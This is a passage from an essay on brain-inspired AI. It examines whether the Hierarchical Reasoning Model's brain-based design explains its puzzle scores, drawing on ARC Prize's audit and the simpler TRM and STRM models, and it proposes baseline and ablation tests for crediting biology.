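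Rapid progress has also contradicted some predictions that AI would be limited by its differences from brains. Zador told Middlebrooks that, until the week he first used ChatGPT, he insisted that a language model without any experience of the physical world could never be good. Researchers at Google and DeepMind who were already using such models told him he was wrong, and he now agrees. When he asked what was wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, GPT-3.5 could not answer properly, but GPT-4 explained the problem at length.

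Still, progress without a mechanism shows only that the mechanism was unnecessary for the abilities AI has gained. It is much weaker evidence about abilities AI still lacks, such as learning a job over a year. It also doesn't show that engineers took the quickest route. Nobody has spent comparable amounts of money and computation on hippocampal modules, so we don't know how well they would have done.

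### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A brain-inspired system may do well for reasons that have little to do with the brain. The clearest example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025.

HRM solves puzzles with two small transformer modules. One updates a fast state, L, which is meant for detailed calculation. The other updates a slow state, H, which is meant for abstract planning. If x is the puzzle, the fast module computes

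L ← f(L + H + x)

twice, and then the slow module computes

H ← g(H + L)

once. HRM does all this twice in each pass and reads its answer from H. It can then make further passes, up to 16 in total, each starting from the states the previous one reached. During training, the program corrects the weights after every pass.

Wang and colleagues related nearly all of this to the brain. They compared the two modules to brain regions that work at different speeds, and said that brain rhythms which regulate learning had inspired the correction after every pass. They also compared HRM with recordings from mice, using the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a network's activity varies in. If the variance is split equally between two directions, the ratio is 2. If nine-tenths of it lies in one direction, the ratio is

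(0.9 + 0.1)² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.2.

Before training, HRM's slow and fast states had nearly equal ratios. After training, the ratio was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, or 3.0 times as high in the slow state. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher regions as in lower ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this similarity was only a correlation, so it does not show that the hierarchy made HRM work.

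HRM has only 27 million parameters, but it solved 40.3% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved 34.5%, and an ordinary transformer of HRM's size, trained on the same data, solved 21.0%. But that transformer lacked both HRM's repeated passes and its hierarchy, so the comparison could not show which mattered.

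### The audit and the simpler rivals

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM solved 32% of a set of hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computation than the transformer.

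The repeated passes mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight roughly doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using repeated passes during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

ARC Prize also found that HRM relied heavily on training with the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on, although it did not train on the test answers. Trained on only those examples, it scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on other puzzles. HRM can only attempt puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data, so it cannot attempt a completely new one. Its score is therefore weak evidence about general intelligence, however much the hierarchy contributed to it.

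*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has one two-layer network instead of two four-layer ones. TRM keeps two states, but the paper explains them without biology. One is the model's current answer, and the other holds its intermediate work. The table gives the published scores on both public ARC sets and on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. The last row shows a further simplification from 2026.

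| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, single pass | 27 million | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | 5–7 million | 91.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

All of these are specialised puzzle solvers. Grok 4, a general language model available in 2025, scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM shares some of HRM's limitations. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 attempts accounted for 10.75 points of TRM's score, and that TRM solved no puzzles when given the wrong puzzle identifier.

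In Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on Sudoku, TRM's score fell from 87.4% to 82.4% when it used two separate networks, as HRM does. Changing how the network learns made a much larger difference. HRM calculates corrections only through the last step of each module. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues considered it more plausible for a brain. TRM calculates corrections through a full cycle of seven steps, which brains probably cannot do. When Jolicoeur-Martineau put HRM's shortcut back, the score fell to 56.5%.

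Later studies also found little need for HRM's two modules. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM with transformers that repeatedly update a single state, and one of these solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. They also disrupted each of HRM's states and found that the developing solution was mainly in the slow state in Sudoku, but that the fast state carried the intermediate path in mazes, so the modules did not have fixed roles as planner and worker. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the split as irrelevant to its analysis and describes other changes that raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9%.

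One part of the biological idea has held up better. TRM's score fell to 71.9% with a single state, so two states did help it. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to avoid this loss. Their model, STRM, has one state, but different parts of the state change at different speeds. After each step, the network's output o changes each entry s of the state by the rule

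s ← (1 − a)s + ao.

If s is 0 and o is 10, an entry with a rate a of 0.5 moves to 5, and one with a rate of 0.1 moves to 1. STRM reads its answer from the slow entries. When Glass and colleagues gave every entry the same rate, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 91.2% to 81.9%. With no averaging, it fell to 55.0%.

Mixing fast and slow processing therefore helped, at least on Sudoku, as Wang and colleagues had suggested based on the brain. But Glass and colleagues think it helps mainly by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles, and engineers had used networks with several speeds long before HRM. The evidence supports mixing speeds much more strongly than using two modules, and it doesn't show that anyone needed to study the cortex to think of either.

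### A test for crediting the brain

HRM's history suggests that researchers should start with a matched baseline before they credit a result to biology. The baseline should lack the brain-inspired mechanism but have the same data, number of parameters, computation and care in tuning, and every other useful part of the design. HRM's original baseline had no repeated passes, so the hierarchy seemed responsible for a gain that came mostly from repetition.

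They also need an ablation that removes only the biological component. The tests of Engram showed that retraining the system without the component is better than disabling it in a finished model.

Finally, they should include the best non-biological rival. Removing a hippocampal module from a system with no other memory would probably hurt performance, since almost any memory is better than none, so the module should also have to beat a well-designed set of notes. MapFormer comes fairly close to meeting all three requirements, because Rambaud and colleagues compared it with RoPE, limited its movements to one number, and tested it against CoPE and PaTH.

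Passing this test would show that a mechanism deserves credit for a result, but not how useful the brain is as a source of ideas. Although HRM's explanation was largely wrong, its design led to TRM, which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, and then to STRM. A defender of brain-inspired AI can fairly count that as a success. To know whether such successes are common, researchers would also have to count the brain-inspired ideas that led nowhere, and compare the overall record with that of ideas from other sources.
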